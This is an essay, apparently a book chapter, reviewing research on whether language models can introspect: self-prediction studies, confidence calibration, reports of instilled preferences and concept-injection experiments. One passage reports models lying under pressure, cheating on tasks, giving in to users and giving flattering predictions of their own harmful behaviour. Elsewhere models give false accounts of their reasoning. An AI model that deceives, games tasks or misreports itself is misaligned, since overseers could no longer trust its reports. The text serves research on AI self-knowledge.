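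Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists, whose average guess was 0.44, to predict the result for homes. They also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. The participants earned no bonus but were more accurate, and their reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did. The participants seem to have had information that their choices alone did not reveal. They were worse at describing how they had combined the features into a decision. Only 35% to 47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

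These results are compatible with the stocking study. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked only about features listed on the screen. Someone might know that size mattered twice as much to her as traffic, but not know that she also tends to prefer whichever home appears on the right.

Even when people can report their reasons, examining those reasons may help less than Korsgaard and Frankfurt suppose. In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have treated reflection as special when it is a mental process like any other. If we can't rely on a belief or desire until we have examined it, we must also examine the examination, and so on without end. But if we can rely on the examination without a further check, it is unclear why we could never have relied on the original belief or desire without one.

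Kornblith also uses psychological research of the kind Nisbett and Wilson reviewed to argue that reflection often fails to correct mistakes. For example, a shopper might ask herself why she prefers the stockings on the right, decide that it must be the finer knit, judge that to be a good reason, and become more confident in her choice. She would have carefully evaluated a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. If human reflection often works like this, it would be unfair to require a machine's reflection to be reliable before calling it reflection.

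### The argument from imitation

Language models raise a further doubt because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people explaining their choices. A model that predicts such text well will produce similar explanations whether or not it can detect anything about itself.

Suppose a model in the first stage of training has to continue a forum post that begins "I turned down the job because". The "I" is a stranger, so the best prediction depends on what people write about turning down jobs. The sentence isn't about the model's internal states, and the exercise doesn't reward the model for representing them. Later, a user asks the finished model why it rejected a loan application. The model can still answer by predicting what people write about such decisions, even though "I" is now supposed to refer to the model, because the first stage of training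 didn't reward it for treating the word differently.

Later stages of training leave more room for self-knowledge. Developers reward answers that people like, and then correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In these stages the model learns from its own text, and it might earn more reward if it could detect that it was uncertain or that an approach was failing. Sceptics reply that a model can tell that an approach is failing by rereading the text, just as it could with someone else's. They add that a mechanism for detecting uncertainty wouldn't necessarily detect anything else, such as the influence of a postcode. This part of their argument is weaker, because it gives reasons why training need not produce self-knowledge, but training has produced many abilities that nobody was aiming for.

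Even when a model describes itself accurately, it may not be using information about its own states. A model writing lines for Ebenezer Scrooge would have him refuse to give to charity, and praise thrift if another character asked about his values. These lines would agree because both draw on what the model has learned about Scrooge. Sceptics suspect that something similar happens when developers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. Training may have changed a single internal description of the assistant the model plays, and both the choices and the self-description may depend on it.

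In that case, the self-description would be true but wouldn't be introspection, because it wouldn't depend on the state that produced the choice. Researchers can tell the two possibilities apart by changing what drives the decision while leaving the shared description alone. If a loan-screening model bases its explanations on a description of itself as a careful lender, it will keep citing payment history even after its decisions start to depend on postcodes.

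### Whether a model can commit itself

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models lack the capacity to be mistaken, which is more basic than self-knowledge. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's outputs.

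Keshet also holds that an agent must be able to treat an action as its own. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it, and can stand by it or disown it. In a language model, the random draw that picks each word makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author. Keshet thinks written reasoning doesn't help, because a system might produce several explanations and keep the most common one without understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing the one it keeps.

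These are premises in an argument about moral responsibility. They apply to reflection only with the added premise that evaluating a reason requires commitments, which Korsgaard and Rousse might well accept. But monitoring an internal state and correctly reporting what influenced a decision do not require commitments, so Keshet's argument doesn't rule out either.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. If chance picked the 7 in the guessing game, a model's report that it chose 7 deliberately is false. But developers can turn the randomness off, and the model will still produce an answer. Any weighing of reasons would have to happen in the computation that produces the scores or in the written reasoning, so we can't tell from the final draw whether it happened.

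Keshet also writes that models never sample their own outputs during training, which is true only of the first stage. In later stages, models learn from their own answers. This doesn't show that they have commitments, but it means their abilities come from more than statistical patterns in other people's language.

It is hard to say what observation would count against the claim that a model's outputs mean nothing to the model itself. Commitment is easier to investigate. Researchers can check whether a model withdraws a claim when new evidence undermines it, and then stops relying on that claim for the rest of the task. They can also use Fleig-Goldstein's test of whether a model changes strategy in pursuit of a goal. Keshet would probably say that a model could pass such tests while only appearing to be committed.

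### The same standard for people and machines

The split-brain patient gave a false reason for choosing the shovel, but nobody concludes from this that people never know their reasons. Models also give false accounts of themselves, including of how they do arithmetic, and it would be inconsistent to conclude from this that machines never reflect. A sceptic who wants to treat machines differently has to rely on the argument from imitation, which doesn't depend on errors.

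The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence that a belief is false from evidence that only takes away the grounds for it. If a wall looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, but you haven't learned that it is some other colour. Similarly, learning how a model was trained takes away the grounds for treating its talk about reasons as evidence of reflection, but doesn't show that the model can't reflect.

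Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model can report its reasons. You ask it to explain a decision, and it gives a fluent, sensible answer. If a model with this ability would do so 99% of the time and a model without it 97% of the time, the answer multiplies the odds by 99/97, which raises the chance to only 20.3%. Now suppose you secretly change what drives the decision, and the explanation changes to match. If this would happen 60% of the time with the ability and 3% of the time without it, the odds are multiplied by 20, and the chance rises from 20% to 83%.

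People also learn to talk about reasons from other people. Nisbett and Wilson list ready-made explanations from the surrounding culture among the sources of people's theories about themselves, and children hear many explanations before they give one. So learning by imitation can't be enough to disqualify a speaker. We trust people more than neural networks because we have other evidence about them.

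Some of that evidence comes from shared biology. Human brains share a general design and evolutionary history, so if a few hundred Americans can report how they weighed the features of a home, other people probably can too. Our own experience of having reasons is limited evidence, since the shoppers presumably felt that they were reporting theirs. A model's explanations resemble human ones because developers trained it on human explanations, so the resemblance is poor evidence of a similar mechanism. Results don't transfer easily between models either, because developers can change the architecture, the training text and the rewards from one version to the next.

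Psychologists can also calibrate human reports against cases where they know the answer, such as which photograph a participant chose, which half of the brain saw the snow, or which weights best explain a hundred choices between homes. From these cases, they have learned to trust people's reports about things they attended to, and to be wary of their reports about the effects of position or about highly practised steps. Researchers have no comparable guide to language models' reports. They could build one, and in some ways they have better tools for it, since they can restart a model from exactly the same state and change a single internal quantity, which they can't do with a person. But they won't learn much about whether a model can report its reasons by testing whether it can report its uncertainty.

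Until such a guide exists, impressions from conversation are a poor substitute. Chandaria and colleagues point out that people readily see a mind in anything that seems to act with a purpose, perhaps because overlooking a real agent was more dangerous for our ancestors than imagining one. In their statistical model, which concerns consciousness, evidence about a system's detailed organisation counts for more than evidence about its surface behaviour.

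Sceptics are right that ordinary conversation can't show that a language model reflects, but those who say no behaviour could show it go too far. A model can learn from human writing what people say about their reasons, but that writing doesn't record what influenced a particular model on a particular occasion. If a model's reports change with those influences, and are more accurate than those of an observer who has seen all the same inputs and outputs, imitation alone can't explain them.

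## Does a model know more about itself than an observer could learn?

You can usually tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to go by what you do or say. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain why it matters for language models. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. Researchers can test a model for privileged access in the same way, without judging how convincing its explanations sound, as long as the observer has the same outward evidence.

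The test has to rule out that the model works out its answer as an outsider would. Suppose a user asks a model whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The model could reason that chatbots often give in, say yes, and be right, but any well-read observer could do the same. The evidence is how much better the model predicts its own behavior than an observer does, and doing better than a badly informed observer shows little.

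### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the observer a lot of help. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical tasks, such as the second letter of their continuation of a sentence, whether the number they gave to continue a sequence would be even, or whether they would advise a business to take the option that made more money. The model had to predict at once, without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the real task in a separate conversation and checked whether its answer matched the prediction.

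At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then *fine-tuned* them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The results below are for kinds of task that did not appear in this training.

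| Target model | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so Llama's lead can't have come from greater general ability. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap either. GPT-3.5, an older model, had a lead of less than one percentage point.

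The predictions also reflected how likely each answer was, although the training examples gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, a perfect self-predictor would say "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, Llama's average error in predicting its own probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7. The observer model's error was 21.3.

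In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour that the model had learned to predict. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, where its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old answers.

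Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers might compute the continuation "Fuji", and later layers might then extract its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response, since a single pass probably can't compute answers that long. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

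If the models do simulate themselves, they use an internal state that an outsider doesn't have, so this is close to monitoring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think it doesn't qualify even as that. They accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they also require the model to represent its state *as* its own. They point out that a model also uses its internal states when it classifies the mood of a review, and nobody calls that introspection. Computing "Fuji" and reading off a letter also gives the model no information about why it would say "Fuji". In the guessing game, a model could predict that it will answer 7 and still be wrong about the reason.

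### The observer who is nearly a twin

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it could predict its own behavior better than a dissimilar observer could, even without special access to itself. Similarly, your sister might predict your taste in food better than a stranger could. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included observers almost identical to the target model. They compared 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

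The researchers measured each model's grammatical preferences by taking pairs of sentences that differed in one word, calculating which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and then asking the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. They didn't, because although the match generally improved as models became more alike, there was no extra improvement when the two were the same model. Even within one model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models had to choose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words where no choice was correct.

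The two studies agree about models that haven't been fine-tuned. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at self-prediction before it. The studies disagree about the lead over observers that models gain after fine-tuning, because Binder's team had no near-twins among its observers. Jack Lindsey takes a middle position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models model themselves better than they model others, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing. A near-twin would have learned almost the same abstractions, so it could run much the same simulation.

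Which experiments count as evidence of introspection also depends on how it is defined. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, and her report depends on her bodily state, but anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation.

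They also made the comparison that Zakharova proposed for Comsa and Shanahan's temperature experiment. Four models nearly always judged their temperature (the randomness setting) to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the setting was. The models were no better at judging the temperature of their own sentences than of other models' sentences, and no better than chance at either. Experimenters can avoid such clues by planting a state that the text doesn't reveal, as they do in concept injection.

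Under this strict definition, even successful self-simulation might not count as introspection. Anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and look at the second letter, which takes about as much work as asking Llama to predict it. The definition is most useful for facts that are harder for an observer to find out, which often include a model's reasons for its output.

### Questions about habits

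Some later tests, reported in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), used no fine-tuning. Models had to predict a particular word of their own response, forecast their choice in an ethical dilemma after written reasoning, identify which of several prompts had produced one of their answers, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did with it (p = 0.02, so chance alone would produce such a lead about one time in fifty). However, the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, and the study did not control for similarity. The clue game was also too easy, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

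In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate judgements were. This result is more interesting because the model could hardly have simulated a long chain of reasoning in one pass. But it only compares the model's forecasts with its own first reactions, so it doesn't show that an observer would have predicted the choices less accurately.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the test to explanations. Researchers gave a predictor either a model's own explanation of an answer or one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage also held for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first. But the other explanations came only from models in different families, which should do badly as observers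 if the similarity argument is right.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to control for general knowledge about AI. They tested 12 models on nine sets of behaviours, including lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users who disputed correct answers. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, asked it to predict the rates, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the target model's behaviour.

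| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |

So the models' answers were somewhat informative about how AI assistants behave, but asking a model about itself added no information and made the answers more flattering. Models given only a description of the situation estimated that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three most advanced models in the study, showed no clear improvement over the smaller models, though the data can't rule out a slight improvement.

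Blandfort and Pawar suggest how this could be consistent with Binder's results. A model computes a single answer within one forward pass, where later layers can use it. No single pass represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations, so the model needs either a record of its behaviour or some stored description of itself to report that. Fine-tuning on such records helped a little, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model could describe what it used to do.

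### Knowing when an answer is right

Confidence is easier to study than habits because researchers can check whether each answer is correct. They often score it with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

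Suppose two systems answer the same five questions, and each gets three right.

| | Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95%, 85%, 60% | 70%, 40% | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| System B | 85%, 70%, 60% | 95%, 40% | 3/6 = 0.5 |

There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. In System A, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them. The exception pairs a correct answer at 60% with a wrong one at 70%. In System B, one wrong answer has a confidence of 95%, higher than all three correct ones. Both systems are 60% accurate with an average confidence of 70%, so they are equally overconfident, but only A's confidence is useful for deciding which answers to trust.

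AUROC depends partly on skill at the task, because it is easier to know when you are right if you are good at the task. To account for this, psychologists compare two numbers. The first, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well someone can tell two things apart, such as trials with and without a faint flash of light. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who reports a flash in 84% of the trials with one and 16% of the trials without one has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

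The second number is *meta-d′*, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If our observer has a d′ of 2 but her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, her ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5. Another person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 2 has a ratio of 1. The two are equally good at spotting the light, but the second person uses all the evidence behind their decisions when rating their confidence.

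The ratio doesn't transfer easily to language models. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that it requires a choice between two alternatives, which a question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" doesn't offer. If you calculate it anyway, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same data and the ratio ends up near 1 regardless. Cacioli instead measured the proportion by which knowing the model's confidence reduced uncertainty about whether its answer was correct.

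Cacioli tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,000 trivia questions. A version of Llama 3 was the least accurate (48% correct), but its confidence was the most informative (AUROC 0.85). Gemma 2 was the most accurate (63%), but its confidence was the least informative (AUROC 0.76). By Cacioli's measure, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for Llama and 15% for Gemma. On a second set of questions, the models' ranking by this measure was unrelated to their ranking by accuracy. Knowing more is therefore a separate ability from knowing when one is right, at least in small models.

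However, Cacioli calculated this confidence from the probabilities of the words the models wrote, and the models didn't report it themselves. The result shows that the output contains information about correctness, and probes show that internal states do too, including those of looped models. This doesn't show that a model can detect that information. In other work that Cacioli cites, more than 78% of the confidence figures that models stated on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, so the reports seem to lose a lot of detail.

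Even when a model reports its confidence accurately, we still need to test whether an observer could predict its correctness equally well. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, models largely agreed about which school and university subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model. A model could therefore seem well calibrated by knowing which subjects are hard for any model. According to Binder and colleagues, an early study that trained models to predict each other's correctness found mixed but generally positive results for self-knowledge.

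### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting an answer, or knowing that it is probably right, is different from knowing what led to it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models know what led to their answers more directly, by giving them reasons the experimenters had chosen. The experimenters invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100.

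As an invented example, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and natural light a weight of 40, and two flats are equal on the other three features. A flat with the highest ceilings and the most light scores −80 + 40 = −40. A flat with the lowest ceilings and a fifth of the maximum light scores 0 + 8 = 8, so Macbeth chooses the second flat. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 such choices for each character. They never told the models the weights, and the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, since a character was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them.

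The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their later choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with those the researchers had picked. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each feature. These reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the choices. For the same models without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

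Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The trained models were nearly as accurate as the people in Morris and colleagues' study of homes, though on a different task.

This is the clearest evidence here for something like a reason report. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the models did it. As in the Scrooge example, fine-tuning might have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly without the description depending on what drove the choices.

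Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this dependence in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They saved copies of it at different stages of the same kind of training. The model learned to act on the instilled preferences long before it could state them. An early copy's choices already correlated with the instilled weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

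They then trained each copy on new characters and measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choices and to reports. In the models that reported accurately, both contributions peaked at layer 38. In the others, the contribution to reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choices peaked at layer 49. This fits the idea that a model can't report a reason that takes effect too late in the pass. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate than training later layers as well.

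Atkinson and colleagues also switched off most of the added training and kept only the parts that mattered most for one task. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the other task to a given level. So the reports and choices relied on many of the same parts. The measure distinguishes groups better than individual models, though, and some accurate models scored low on it. Those models may have reported their preferences accurately for reasons unrelated to their choices.

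Letting the model reason in writing before it answered also helped. Its reports then stayed fairly accurate even at stages where its immediate reports were poor. People who count written reasoning as a loop would expect this. But the model could also have imagined a few choices and inferred the preference from them, as an observer would. The researchers ran this check only once.

Even when a model's choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, the reports describe what usually influences the model and may miss what influenced a particular choice, such as the order in which the flats were listed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for such influences by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the range of numbers a short program could return as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's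 inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved on new cases and on different kinds of prompt. They don't claim that this involves privileged access, since a model could learn which edits usually matter without detecting what influenced it.

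These experiments don't require a model to judge its reasons, for example whether low ceilings are a good reason to choose a flat. Gemma's mistake would make a better test of this, because the model would have to recognise that the names had misled it, work through the arithmetic instead, and stop relying on names the next time it read a program.

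## Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model's internal states normally depend on the text it is given, so it is hard to tell whether the model detects those states or works them out from the text. In one kind of experiment, researchers measure a model's internal states on a set of sentences, label each sentence according to the result, and show the model some labelled examples. Correct labels on new sentences would suggest that the model detects its own states, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the words alone, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When they scrambled the labels to no longer match the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

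Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by planting states that the text didn't reveal, a method he called *concept injection*. He first published the results in October 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

### How concept injection works

To plant the concept of bread in a model, experimenters give it the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its internal state at one layer, just before the reply. They do the same for many other words and subtract the average of those states from the one for bread. The difference is the concept's vector. If the internal state had only three numbers, with (3, 1, 4) for bread and an average of (2, 2, 1), the vector would be (1, −1, 3). The experimenters then start a new conversation, multiply the vector by a chosen strength, and add the result to the model's state at a chosen layer. At a strength of 2, they would add (2, −2, 6).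 The text of the conversation stays the same.

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, he added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. Another model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. He also ran the conversation without an injection to count false alarms, since a model that always claimed to detect something would otherwise seem able to detect injections.

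He proposed four criteria for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claiming knowledge the model lacks |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | Repeating a true fact learned in training, such as "I am a transformer" |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through text the model has written | Noticing an obsession with bread by rereading several sentences about bread |
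| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as something it is thinking | Starting with "I am thinking about" and then giving in to an urge to write "bread" |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter controls the state. Requiring the model to report the injection before it writes the concept's name tests internality. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. An urge to write "bread" isn't enough for a model to tell whether a thought has been injected, so a model that answers yes must have done some further processing.

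### Four experiments on Claude

Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4.1, which detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts at the best layer and strength. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 runs without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them before unrelated questions whose answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only as a way to bring up the injected concept. When he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections. It did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything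 unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies looked introspective.

In a second experiment, he injected an unrelated concept while the model was reading a sentence. He then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the sentence they were reading.

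The third experiment comes closer to testing whether a model knows the reasons for its output. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an irrelevant answer, such as "bread", for it. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its internal states *before* the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the concept afterwards, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. So the model was apparently checking the word against what it had been inclined to write.

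Like the patient who explained the shovel, the model then made up a reason why bread had come to mind, treating the word as its own answer. So even if a model can detect a trace of its earlier intention, we can't assume that the reason it gives is also based on that trace.

Finally, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their internal states resembled that word's vector, but only slightly when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the resemblance had disappeared by the last layer, so the thought had little effect on the writing. This shows that models can alter their internal states when instructed, but Lindsey notes that doing so may not require introspection.

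### From the injection to the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected concepts at layer 37 and broke down the activity of later layers into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or kind of phrase.

The researchers found that the model answers no by default. Features in layers 45 to 61, which they call *gates*, promote this answer. An injection activates other features, called *evidence carriers*, in the layers just above the injection. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers left the injection in place but returned the main gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect. Some respond to a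 specific topic, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of subject.

Detection depends heavily on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that didn't, so its answers gave no useful indication of whether there had been an injection. The researchers traced the change through saved versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Training it to imitate good replies didn't help. *Direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one, almost eliminated false alarms while preserving some correct detections. The subject matter of the pairs wasn't critical, but shuffling which reply was labelled as better removed almost all of the benefit.

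This later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's internal states associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when permanently added to the model, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The usual detection rates therefore underestimate how much information about an injection is available to the model.

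Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models can tell where a concept has been injected. They showed three open models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one word or at none, and asked which word they had altered. They used the model's scores for the first token of its answer, so the model couldn't rely on anything it had already written. On average, the models picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general.

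Each attention layer has several *heads*, which run in parallel and can look up different things. In all three models, a group of 32 middle-layer heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When Zou and colleagues redirected these later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word. Macar and colleagues found that removing the output of a whole attention layer made little difference, and that the feedforward networks mattered more. The two results are compatible because Zou's models had to locate the change in the text, and only attention can carry that information from one position to another.

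### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B detected 54% of the injections, but it correctly named the concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple", which was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B. The models' wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. They should have been related to the injected concept if the models could partly identify it.

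Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector once the prompt ended, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that the vector then gradually pushes its writing towards the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a change in themselves and then guess at its cause.

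However, *Latent Introspection*, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, suggests that a model retains more information about a planted concept than its answers show. This is the experiment that altered the cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without altering the text. In one version, the model had to pick the planted concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, a late layer's scores carried 1.66 bits about which concept had been planted, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The scores identified programming almost every time it was planted, but never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a planted concept can keep affecting a model's choices without the model recognising it as planted.

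The yes-or-no question showed a larger effect, but it depended on the prompt. With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Pearson-Vogel's team also worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. The difference between injected and normal runs was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then shrank sharply before the output.

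Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well without a document, and best with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as giving it the true explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompts seem to affect whether a model will report an unusual state, and the effect varies from model to model.

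Training can make these reports much more reliable. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B on injections of 40 concepts. He added each vector only at the last token of the prompt. Before training, the model had detected and named an injected concept in only 1 of 240 trials. Afterwards, it correctly named 85% of 20 new concepts at the weakest strength he tested, with no false alarms in 60 runs. At the strongest, it still reported 95% of the injections but named only 55% of the concepts. The result shows that a small model's architecture allows it to learn both to detect and to name injected concepts, but we can infer little from it about what models do without such training.

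### An anomaly detector in an artificial setting

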